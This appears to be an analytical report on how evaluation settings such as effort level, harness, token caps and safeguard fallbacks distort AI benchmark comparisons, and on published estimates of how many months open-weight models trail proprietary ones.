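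Readers also need to know what a "plus or minus" figure means. CAISI and Epoch AI both show one standard error, so the 95% confidence interval is about twice as wide. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations.

### The Grok 3 chart

When xAI launched its Grok 3 model in February 2025, it published a chart showing two versions of Grok 3 ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Their top scores used a method called cons@64, in which the model answers each question 64 times and is graded on its most common answer. OpenAI employees objected that the chart had no cons@64 score for o3-mini. With one answer per question, o3-mini at high effort scored higher than both versions of Grok 3. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had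 published similar charts comparing its own models.

Voting can change a score a lot. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 20% of the time. Out of 64 answers, about 26 will be right and at most about 13 will share the same wrong answer, so the vote is almost always correct. But if one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time instead, the vote will usually be wrong.

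A cons@64 score validly measures what a model can do with 64 times the output. Comparing it with another model's single-answer score introduces an elicitation confound, even if both models have thinking on.

### How evaluators report their settings

CAISI's appendices to its assessment of GLM-5.2 are detailed enough for a reader to find many possible confounds, including the borrowed mathematics prompt, the 8-bit weights, the token budgets and the disabled safeguards described earlier. In the appendices, CAISI also explains that the safety tests, unlike the capability tests, used the public configurations.

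CAISI used a statistical model to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 32 on a hacking benchmark from a subset of the tasks. Two asterisks mark the score as an estimate, which readers can easily miss. The description of the setup gives GLM-5.2's thinking level (maximum) but not the proprietary models' levels, so readers can't confirm from it that CAISI matched them.

Epoch AI tests all models with an empty system prompt and each service's default temperature. For most of its own benchmarks, it also publishes logs that show every exchange with the model, the token counts and the grading. A log can reveal a fault that the evaluator never noticed, which a list of settings can't do. Epoch AI keeps most FrontierMath logs private to protect the questions. It publishes code nearly identical to the code it ran, and plans to identify the exact version for each run.

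Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, puts the effort level in the model's name, which is a simple way to stop people from quoting a score without its effort level. Its *Kimi K3* page lists the model as "Kimi K3 (Max)" and also gives its token prices.

ARC Prize could do the same with harnesses in its main results table, which leaves them unlabelled.

### The Kimi K3 release table

Far more people see developers' release tables than evaluators' appendices. When Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight Kimi models, launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published a table comparing the model with five others. The table first appeared in Kimi's *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence*, and a revised version is on Kimi's model card.

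The column headings give the effort level, which is "xhigh" for GPT-5.5 and "max" for every other model. The footnotes show that the models often ran in different harnesses. On several coding benchmarks, Kimi K3 ran in Moonshot's Kimi Code, the Claude models in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex. These rows therefore compare combinations of model and harness, although the column headings name only the models.

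Moonshot's own harness, Kimi Code, doesn't seem to have given Kimi K3 much of an advantage. On DeepSWE, a software benchmark, K3 scored 67.5 in Kimi Code and 67.3 in the generic mini-SWE-agent. On Moonshot's private coding benchmark, it did slightly better in Claude Code (73.7) than in Kimi Code (72.9).

Many of the rivals' scores come from other organisations. The row for Terminal-Bench 2.1 combines Moonshot's own run with scores from Z.ai, OpenAI and Artificial Analysis. Moonshot says it chose each rival's best score across harnesses, which is a clear and generous rule. But the scores could still differ because of hardware, time limits or test dates.

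The footnotes change how several of Kimi K3's leads should be read.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Rival | Detail in the footnotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web search) | 91.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.4 | Kimi K3 scored 90.4 without summaries of earlier text |
| SWE-Marathon (long software tasks) | 42.0 | Claude Fable 5, 35.0 | Claude switched to a fallback on 35% of tasks |
| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 (private) | 72.9 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 64.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards led to refusals on 10 of 80 tasks |

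If the ten refusals each scored zero, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 74 on the other 70 tasks, so Kimi K3's 8-point lead may reflect refusals more than coding ability. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 Sol is the better model, because Kimi K3 could also have scored above 72.9 on those 70 tasks. A company that needs help with security work should care about the refusals, but someone comparing coding ability should look at the scores both with and without the refused tasks.

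Scores also changed between the two versions of the table. Kimi K3's score on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, rose from 73.2 to 76.5, which moved it from fifth to second among the six models. No footnote explains the change. Claude Fable 5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 84.6 to 88.0, even though both versions list the same harness and source. This cut Kimi K3's lead from 3.7 points to 0.3.

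Even the sampling settings reported for Kimi K3 are inconsistent. The launch article gives a top_p of 1.0 for all the model's results, while the model card gives 0.95 for single-step tasks such as GPQA Diamond. Both report a GPQA Diamond score of 93.5, so Moonshot probably corrected the description without repeating the test. The effect on the score is likely to be small, but someone who tried to reproduce the result from the launch article would have used the wrong setting.

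Moonshot discloses more than many developers do, including details that weaken its own case. The biggest omissions are each model's token use and the margins of error. Many rows also don't give the number of runs, so a reader can't tell whether a one-point lead is more than chance variation.

### The Claude Fable 5 release table

Anthropic's June 2026 table for Claude Fable 5 shows why reports should list safeguards among the settings. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but safety classifiers in Fable 5 can pass a request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to R&D World (2026), this fallback is why Fable 5 scored 84.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Mythos 5 scored 88.0. Agentpedia, a website about AI agents, reports that Fable 5 used the fallback in 20.9% of trials. An open-weight model that scored 86 would beat Fable 5 but lose to Mythos 5.

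Outside testers had trouble with the same safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some prompts or Opus 4.8 answered them instead. A chart in another copy of the article puts the fallback rate on ProgramBench, a programming test, at 100%. In Moonshot's table, Kimi K3 scores 77.8 on ProgramBench and Fable 5 scores 76.8. The table labels the Fable 5 column "with fallback" but gives no fallback rate for that benchmark.

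Combining scores from two companies' tables can exaggerate a model's lead. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Moonshot lists Kimi K3 at 30.8, GPT-5.6 Sol at 29.7 and Fable 5 at 29.1. Vellum, which sells AI development tools, quotes a later Anthropic table that lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 19.6 and Fable 5 at 17.1. Kimi K3 leads Fable 5 by 1.7 points in Moonshot's table, but would appear to lead by almost 14 if its score were compared with Anthropic's figure. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a zero wherever its safeguards intervened, but this can't explain the 10-point difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot used a public subset of 600 tasks, so the two companies may have run different tasks.

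Anthropic does better at reporting effort. It says that Fable 5 scores highest among leading models on FrontierCode, a coding test, even at medium effort. The model's system card, a technical report published with it, gives results at several effort levels, so readers can check this. According to Digital Applied (2026), Fable 5's score on the benchmark's Diamond set rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at max, while GPT-5.5's stayed at 5–6%. A buyer can use these results to choose an effort level as well as a model.

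### Proposed standards and official guidance

Zhang, Xu and colleagues want every agent score to come with a "harness card" that covers seven areas:

- where the agent runs, and its limits on steps and time
- its tools and error messages
- how the harness shortens, retrieves and stores text
- when it retries, delegates or stops
- what it logs
- how it checks the model's work
- what the agent may do without human approval

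They accept two kinds of model comparison. In a locked comparison, every model runs in one disclosed harness. In a factorial comparison, the evaluator runs every model in at least two harnesses and reports how often the ranking reverses. The evaluator also reports a statistic called partial eta-squared:

partial eta-squared = interaction / (interaction + error)

Here, interaction is the sum of squares for the interaction between model and harness, and error is the sum of squares for variation between repeated runs. The researchers' published runs give a value of about 0.92, so chance differences between runs explain little of the interaction they found. But this calculation doesn't account for chance in their choice of 100 tasks, and they warn that the statistic tends to be too high in small grids.

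The card has no field for the effort level, provider or precision, so an evaluator has to report these separately. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report a cap of 4,096 output tokens per reply and otherwise default settings for all three models. Because they report the cap, readers can ask whether it cut off any thinking, but they would need the truncation rate to find out.

Based on their budget experiments, McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report scores over a range of computing budgets, state their other choices explicitly, and use the same range of budgets when comparing generations of models. Their own paper is a good example of stating choices explicitly. They explain that they re-ran any attempt in which a single reply took more than 90 minutes, and left the grading model's tokens out of the count. They also warn that their scores aren't directly comparable with published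 ones, because they used subsets of the benchmarks and larger budgets.

In January 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, and took comments until March 31. The draft covers the objectives of an evaluation, how to run the tests, and how to analyse and report the results.

The international network built on this draft in a guide it completed in July, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network takes three principles for choosing settings from NIST: comparability, similarity to real use, and control of costs. It asks evaluators to report the effort level, sampling settings, provider, safeguards, number of trials, and how they combined the results. It also asks them to keep full logs and record the exact version of their code.

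NIST has since moved on to another kind of test, which measures how much AI improves people's performance. Its evaluation centre, now called CAISSI, published a draft on these tests in November and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Comments are open until February 22.

According to the network's guide, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means a result shouldn't come from a fault in the test, should hold outside the test, and should be the same when someone repeats it. An output cap that cuts off a model's answers could violate the requirement for internal validity, and failing to record the cap would make the result hard to reproduce.

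The code is mainly about finding dangerous abilities, so a company can satisfy it by testing its own model thoroughly, even if it doesn't test an open-weight rival the same way. The network's guide covers comparisons but leaves the choice of rule to the evaluator. Official guidance is therefore more useful for finding out how a comparison was done than for ensuring that it was fair.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

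Testing several effort levels and harnesses multiplies the number of runs, which raises the cost. Zhang, Xu and colleagues spent $216 testing three models in three harnesses, with two runs of each combination. At the same average price, testing two models in two harnesses with one run each would cost about $48. Harder tasks and higher effort can cost far more, and the international network says that what evaluators with little money should do first remains an open question. But cost is an objection only to extra experiments, since recording the settings and token counts of a completed test costs almost nothing.

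A developer may want to keep secret the system prompt or harness that makes its product better than its rivals'. It can still publish the harness's name, version and limits without releasing the code. ISED suggests sharing different amounts of detail with the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer of the tested model.

Evaluators have more reason to keep test questions secret than settings, because developers may train future models on any questions that become public. ISED recommends holding back a large share of the questions, which an evaluator can do while still publishing every setting.

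**Hidden reasoning.** Evaluators outside Anthropic and OpenAI can't publish reasoning that the company doesn't return. They can report the effort level, the number of tokens billed and whether the service returned a summary of the reasoning, and write "unknown" for the rest. An explicit "unknown" is more useful than a gap, which leaves the reader unsure whether the evaluator checked.

A standard form could also encourage people to fill in boxes without making the test any fairer. ISED warns that rigid templates could encourage gaming. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not stop someone from choosing a harness because it favours one model. Publishing the rule for choosing settings before the test makes this harder, because readers can see any later change.

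### A specimen report

This example uses the invented comparison from earlier, in which the winner depended on the rule. The extra details are also invented. The comparison now allows for random noise and assumes a benchmark of 500 questions.

The evaluator wanted to find out which model, at its best, answers more of the hard technical questions correctly. They chose maximum effort and each developer's recommended settings before the test began, and added two more runs to see whether the ranking would change.

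| Run | Open-weight | Proprietary | Lead, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum effort (main result) | 78% | 76% | Open-weight by 2 ± 5.2 points |
| Maximum effort, 30,000-token cap | 70% | 76% | Proprietary by 6 ± 5.5 points |
| Thinking off | 50% | 60% | Proprietary by 10 ± 6.1 points |

Settings for the main result:

| | Open-weight | Proprietary |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Weights released September 1 | Version dated September 15 |
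| Test dates | November 3–5 | November 3–5 |
| Provider | Evaluator's own servers | Developer's API |
| Precision | 8-bit, as in the developer's service | Unknown |
| Average tokens per question | 80,000 | 30,000 |
| Average cost per question | $0.20 | $0.30 |
| Output cap | 250,000 tokens; 3 answers reached it | 250,000 tokens; none reached it |
| Prompt | The question and a request for a final answer | The same |
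| System prompt | None | None sent; the service may add one |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, top_p 0.95 | Service defaults |
| Harness and tools | None | None |
| Attempts per question | 1 | 1 |
| Failed requests | 4, all successful on retry | 9, all successful on retry |
| Refusals | 0 | 2, counted as wrong |
| Other settings tried | None | None |
| Check against the developer's GPQA Diamond score | Within 1 point | Within 1 point |

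In the capped run, the evaluator's software stopped the open-weight model's reasoning at 30,000 tokens and prompted it to answer. The evaluator has no financial ties to either developer and has published the code and logs, but not the test questions.

There was no clear difference between the models at maximum effort. The proprietary model did better with thinking off and slightly better with the 30,000-token cap. The test didn't cover agent tasks or either developer's chat app.

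## Judging published estimates of the open-weight gap

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones are usually given as the number of months since proprietary models first reached the level of today's best open-weight model. The estimates published in 2026 ranged from about one month to ten. Most were based on models with thinking on, so differences in thinking mode can't explain much of the spread.

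### Eight months or two

In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading US models. CAISI ran each model at its highest thinking level, used the same agent harness and weighted-token budgets for all of them, and served DeepSeek's weights itself with the developer's recommended settings. DeepSeek's own published results implied a lag of about two months.

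| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
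| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall ability | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

Claude Opus 4.6 came out 11 weeks before DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the five science and mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek averaged 90.6% and Opus 88.8%. On the other four, DeepSeek averaged 49% and Opus 62%. One evaluator produced all these scores under a single policy on settings. Someone who saw only the science and mathematics results would put DeepSeek level with a model less than three months older. Most of the difference between a two-month and an eight-month estimate of the gap therefore appears from the choice of benchmarks, without any change in settings.

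### What a gap of 460 points means

The overall ability scores come from a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. CAISI treated each model as a student and each task as an exam question, then used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate every model's ability and every task's difficulty. In this version of the theory, the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

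chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI rescales the result so that 400 points correspond to ten times the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro,

ratio of odds = 10^((1260 − 800) / 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

How this looks in percentages depends on the difficulty of the task.

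| DeepSeek's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The same gap in ability produces a difference of 51 percentage points on a hard task and 9 on an easy one, so it is barely visible on benchmarks where both models score above 90%.

Whole-benchmark scores also understate the gap. GPT-5.5's odds on the hacking benchmark are only about five times DeepSeek's, because a benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty. Suppose both models easily solve a third of the tasks, neither can solve another third, and on the remaining third DeepSeek has a 50% chance and GPT-5.5 has 93%. GPT-5.5's odds on that last third would be about 13 times DeepSeek's, but the overall scores would be 50% and 64%, which is less than double the odds.

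The scale is reliable only if the statistical model behind it is roughly right. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks often have far fewer test-takers and far more questions than the human exams for which the standard tools were built. The abilities of AI models may also fall into clusters. They are writing about the technique in general, but CAISI's 35 models are a very small sample by the standards of exam statistics. A single ability score also can't represent a model that is strong at mathematics and weak at hacking, as DeepSeek V4 Pro appears to be.

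### How much the settings could explain

Elicitation could explain all of DeepSeek's deficit to Opus 4.6 only if CAISI's setup lowered DeepSeek's score by 14 points more than Opus's on the hacking benchmark, 16 more on PortBench and 17 more on ARC-AGI-2. In the three-harness experiment described earlier, switching from the minimal to the full harness helped one model 4.5 points more than another. If CAISI's setup put DeepSeek at a disadvantage of about 5 points on all three benchmarks, removing it would close roughly a third of the deficit. That might shorten the lag from eight months to six, but it is very unlikely to shorten it to two.

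CAISI suspects that its system prompt, harness and token budget lowered its SWE-bench Verified scores. This concern deserves some weight because PortBench and the hacking tasks ran in the same harness. But a setup that lowers every model's score by the same amount doesn't change the gap. Even if the setup caused all of DeepSeek's 5-point deficit to Opus on SWE-bench Verified, the much larger deficits on other benchmarks would remain. One is on ARC-AGI-2, a set of separate puzzles where the agent harness and its budget shouldn't matter.

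A serious configuration fault could distort a model's score more than an unsuitable harness. CAISI's check on GPQA Diamond would probably miss a fault that affects only long conversations, so such a fault could still have affected the agent benchmark results.

The evidence on token budgets is better. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, and GLM-5.2 about as well as models released four months earlier. When AISI raised the budget twentyfold, to 50 million tokens, and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same proprietary ones, so the estimated lag didn't change, at least on tasks of this kind. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates the open-weight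 models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

### Benchmark choice and training on the test

When CAISI, a US agency, reports that a Chinese model is far behind, readers may suspect that it picked the tests to get that result. CAISI says it committed to its overall suite in advance and didn't select benchmarks based on results. This rules out one kind of cherry-picking, but even a suite chosen in good faith reflects its designers' priorities. CAISI gives five subject areas equal weight, so for DeepSeek a single puzzle benchmark counts as much as three mathematics benchmarks combined. Developers make similar choices, usually when they already know the scores.

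Training on public test material is another possible reason why DeepSeek did better on its own selection. A model may have seen the actual questions and answers during training, which is called contamination, or its developer may have trained it on many tasks that closely resemble the benchmark without including its questions. Either would inflate the model's scores on public benchmarks. PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2 are meant to prevent contamination.

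CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 allows a rough test, because it includes a public and a private software benchmark. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI reported these scores:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 26.4 |
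| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% | 29.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% | 33.6 |

The open-weight models drop the most, as would be expected if their developers had trained harder for the public test, but Claude Opus 4.8 drops almost as much. The two benchmarks also test different skills, since one involves fixing bugs and the other involves rewriting whole programs in another language. The table is therefore good evidence against Z.ai's claim, but only weak evidence about what caused the drops.

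An older result also suggests that secret questions don't fully explain the gap. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it scored 93.1% on SMT 2025, slightly ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark that is also public, it scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Open-weight models seem to have been weaker at long agent tasks whether or not the questions were secret.

A 2026 forum analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models lagged by 8–10 months on private benchmarks and 4–6 months on public ones. Training on public tests would produce that pattern, but so could elicitation. Evaluators may send private benchmark questions to an outside host, and if that host serves the open-weight model badly, the model's scores would fall mostly on those benchmarks. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and still found a wide gap on PortBench, so bad hosting can't be the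 full explanation.

### Epoch AI's four months

In May 2026, the same month as CAISI's eight-month estimate, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one scale. The average gap was 8 index points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The index takes each model's highest score on each benchmark, whatever the thinking effort or provider. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that the aim is to capture the upper end of a model's abilities. This rule keeps a faulty host from lowering an open-weight model's score, provided that someone also ran the model on a good host. It also keeps a low-effort run from lowering a model's score.

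The best-score rule gives some models more chances than others, though. GPT-5.2 appears in the data at five effort levels, so it can have up to five chances at its best score, while a model tested once has one. Low-effort runs rarely score highest, so the advantage is probably small. A bigger limitation is that Epoch AI runs only 13 of the index's current 59 benchmarks. Scores for another 32 come from outside leaderboards, and scores for the other 14 come from developers' reports. The rule can't correct a score from an unsuitable harness if no better run exists.

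The definition of lag matters at least as much. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of the index. If Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's actual estimate to be higher, the average lag would be six months instead of four.

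The same index scores can give different estimates of the gap, depending on which proprietary model's release it is counted from. Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, scored 151.6, just above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Counting from the release of GPT-5, the model it had overtaken, Kimi was more than eight months behind. Counting from the release of the first proprietary model to score above 151.6, it was five months behind, if that model was Gemini 3 Pro.

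CAISI says DeepSeek V4 Pro performs like GPT-5, "released about 8 months ago". Measuring the lag from the matched model's release can make it look longer than Epoch AI's method would. But CAISI also fitted trend lines to the leading US and Chinese models and found them about eight months apart, so the figure doesn't depend only on GPT-5's release date.

The two organisations also compared different models. CAISI compared Chinese models with US ones, while Epoch AI compared open-weight models with the overall frontier. DeepSeek V4 Pro had no index score in Epoch AI's data, so it couldn't affect the four-month average.

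Under the stricter catching-up rule, Epoch AI's estimate is six months, only about two months shorter than CAISI's. CAISI's use of private benchmarks could easily account for that difference. Epoch AI warns that its own estimate may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. That leaves little for differences in elicitation to explain, although they may have moved the two estimates closer together or further apart.

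### Hacking ability

Several groups have measured the gap in hacking ability on its own, because it determines how long defenders have before anyone can download a model with a given level of skill.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, is the best-studied case. CAISI matched it to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and so did AISI on its short hacking tasks. The two institutes used different tasks and budgets, so their agreement is reassuring. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few tests of this length. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of the task, which a poor harness could make more likely.

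By October, the best open-weight model for hacking was GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that it scored where the proprietary frontier had been six to seven months earlier on a version of Epoch AI's index limited to cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

| Model | Released | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
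| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | – | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | – | 171 |

They add that some models' scores rest on only a few tests. The lag is longer than the four months that CAISI and AISI found for GLM-5.2, but open-weight models hadn't necessarily slipped further behind. Epoch AI measured the lag in mid-October, while the July estimates counted from GLM-5.2's release. April's proprietary models also made an unusually large jump, and AISI had warned that its four-month figure couldn't be used to predict that open-weight models would repeat it.

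### The independent tests of Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 looked much closer to the frontier when it appeared in July 2026. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), it ranked above the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8 and level with GPT-5.6 Sol in the general text ranking of Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

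A week later, the British and US institutes published joint tests with a very different result. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the target, while the best proprietary models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

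With a limit of 100 million tokens, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated network attack. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable proprietary models completed it in six and seven of ten.

The simplest explanation for the contrast with Arena is the choice of benchmark, since Arena voters judge chat answers, not whether a model can break into a network. Settings may also have contributed. The institutes ran only a selection of tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate has a wide margin of error. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was 21.4% in CAISI's earlier assessment and 24% here. Shifts of two or three points are too small to cast doubt on a result of 0 against 20 flaws.

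The institutes turned off the proprietary models' system-level safeguards, which is right for measuring what each model can do. But members of the public would use those models with the safeguards on, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Ranking the models by what an ordinary user could get them to do could therefore reverse the ranking by ability.

### Six measures of one model's lag

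Kimi K3 always thinks, so nobody can blame the spread of estimates for it on a thinking switch left off.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated its lag on two indexes. One is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which gives agent tasks and short coding problems 58% of the weight. The other is Epoch AI's index, for which scaling01 made a preliminary estimate, partly from Moonshot's own scores. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index from Artificial Analysis, the Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time.

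Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, built a composite for the research firm SemiAnalysis. It averages four benchmarks of coding, web research and office work. They ran most of the tests themselves, using the sampling settings on each open-weight model's card and software from the time of the model's release, which is a reasonable form of matched elicitation.

| Measure | Kimi K3's position |
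|---|---|
| Moonshot's table of 35 benchmarks | Ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, Claude Fable 5 on 12 |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Above Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 months behind |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days behind, or about 3.1 months |
| Epoch AI's index, nearest models | 4.4–5.3 months behind |
| Epoch AI's index, trend lines | 6.1 months behind |

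Most of this spread comes from differences in what the measures include. As scaling01 points out, Moonshot's table has no tests of hacking or long documents and little advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's index includes FrontierMath, on which Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

Estimates also differ somewhat because they use different dating rules. Models appear every few weeks and rarely have equal scores, so scaling01 gives a range for the gap, using the proprietary models that score just below and just above Kimi K3. Fitting smooth trend lines to the same index adds another month or so. Raschka counts from the day the weights became public, which for Kimi K3 was later than the announcement.

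These measures all look backward, to when the frontier was at Kimi K3's level. Looking forward, scaling01 projects when Chinese models will reach today's frontier. If the trend lines hold, Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, 11 months after its release. "Six months behind" and "eleven months behind" could therefore both be accurate descriptions of the same graph.

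The composite also doesn't show which model is better to work with. Cloutier and colleagues say that SemiAnalysis still prefers Claude Fable 5 for its daily work, both because Anthropic's surrounding products are better and because developers can easily train models on tasks that mimic public benchmarks. The preference alone doesn't show how much is due to differences between harnesses and how much to differences between benchmarks and real work.

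### Models nobody outside can test

These lags all depend on when companies choose to release their models. Anthropic employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, according to scaling01, but outside partners got it only in April. Cloutier and colleagues suppose that Mythos finished training in mid-February, which would be 114 days before the public release of Claude Fable 5. If so, Kimi K3 came out five weeks after Fable 5 but about five months after Anthropic finished a comparable or stronger model.

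The choice of dates affects what the lag means, but it doesn't change any score. A company choosing a model can use only released models, so it should measure the lag between public release dates. Someone who wants to know how far ahead the leading laboratories are should add the time those laboratories hold back finished models and subtract the time open-weight developers take to publish theirs, though outsiders know neither figure well.

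### Whether the gap is closing

The evidence on the trend is even less consistent than the evidence on the size of the gap.

Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months, for January 2023 to October 2025, to four months in early 2026. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6–10 months, for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, to 4–7 months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag in the length of tasks that models can complete at about 4.4 months. It estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for proprietary ones. If those rates continued, the gap would close.

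Cloutier and colleagues report that the time open-weight models take to catch up has halved with each era of AI development. They measure from the first leading model of an era until an open-weight model passes it. Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, but GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests. The measured time therefore depends on the choice of starting model and on where an era is taken to begin.

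*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended a straight line through the lags on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that it reached zero on December 3, a date that has now passed. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 Artificial Analysis benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

On December 3, Raschka measured the lag on the company's Progress Index. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The proprietary leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best US open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

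Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Over the next 29 days, the lag grew by 29 days because no better open-weight model appeared. An estimate made just after a major open-weight release will show a smaller gap than one made just before, so anyone comparing two estimates needs to check that both measure the lag at the same point, either the model's release or the day of the estimate.

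### What holds under any reasonable settings

The best-supported conclusion is that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind proprietary models at release. Two results imply this lag. CAISI, whose tests included a private software benchmark, found that GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to GPT-5.2's. Cloutier and colleagues used a different set of benchmarks and different software, and found that GLM-5.2 surpassed GPT-5.2. Two such different setups would be unlikely to agree if the estimates mainly reflected elicitation.

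Proprietary models also keep a clear lead on long hacking tasks and the hardest private benchmarks. The lead is often 15 points or more, and it appears with different harnesses, budgets and hosts. The gap also appears in work outside benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the leading proprietary models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

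It is equally safe to say that the leading open-weight models trail by months, not years. None of the retrospective estimates puts the gap at a full year or more, even on private tests.

The exact number of months is unreliable. Changing only the rule for when a model has caught up moves Epoch AI's estimate from four months to six, and changing the benchmarks moves Kimi K3 from about one month behind to more than four. If a special harness shifted scores by a few points, that could add or remove another month or two. Claims that Kimi K3 is better or worse overall than Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol are just as unreliable, because the order changes from one reasonable set of tests to another.

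A buyer can't tell from these lags which model offers more for the money, because the estimates mostly compare models near their best and leave out price. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at the developers' prices, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.28.
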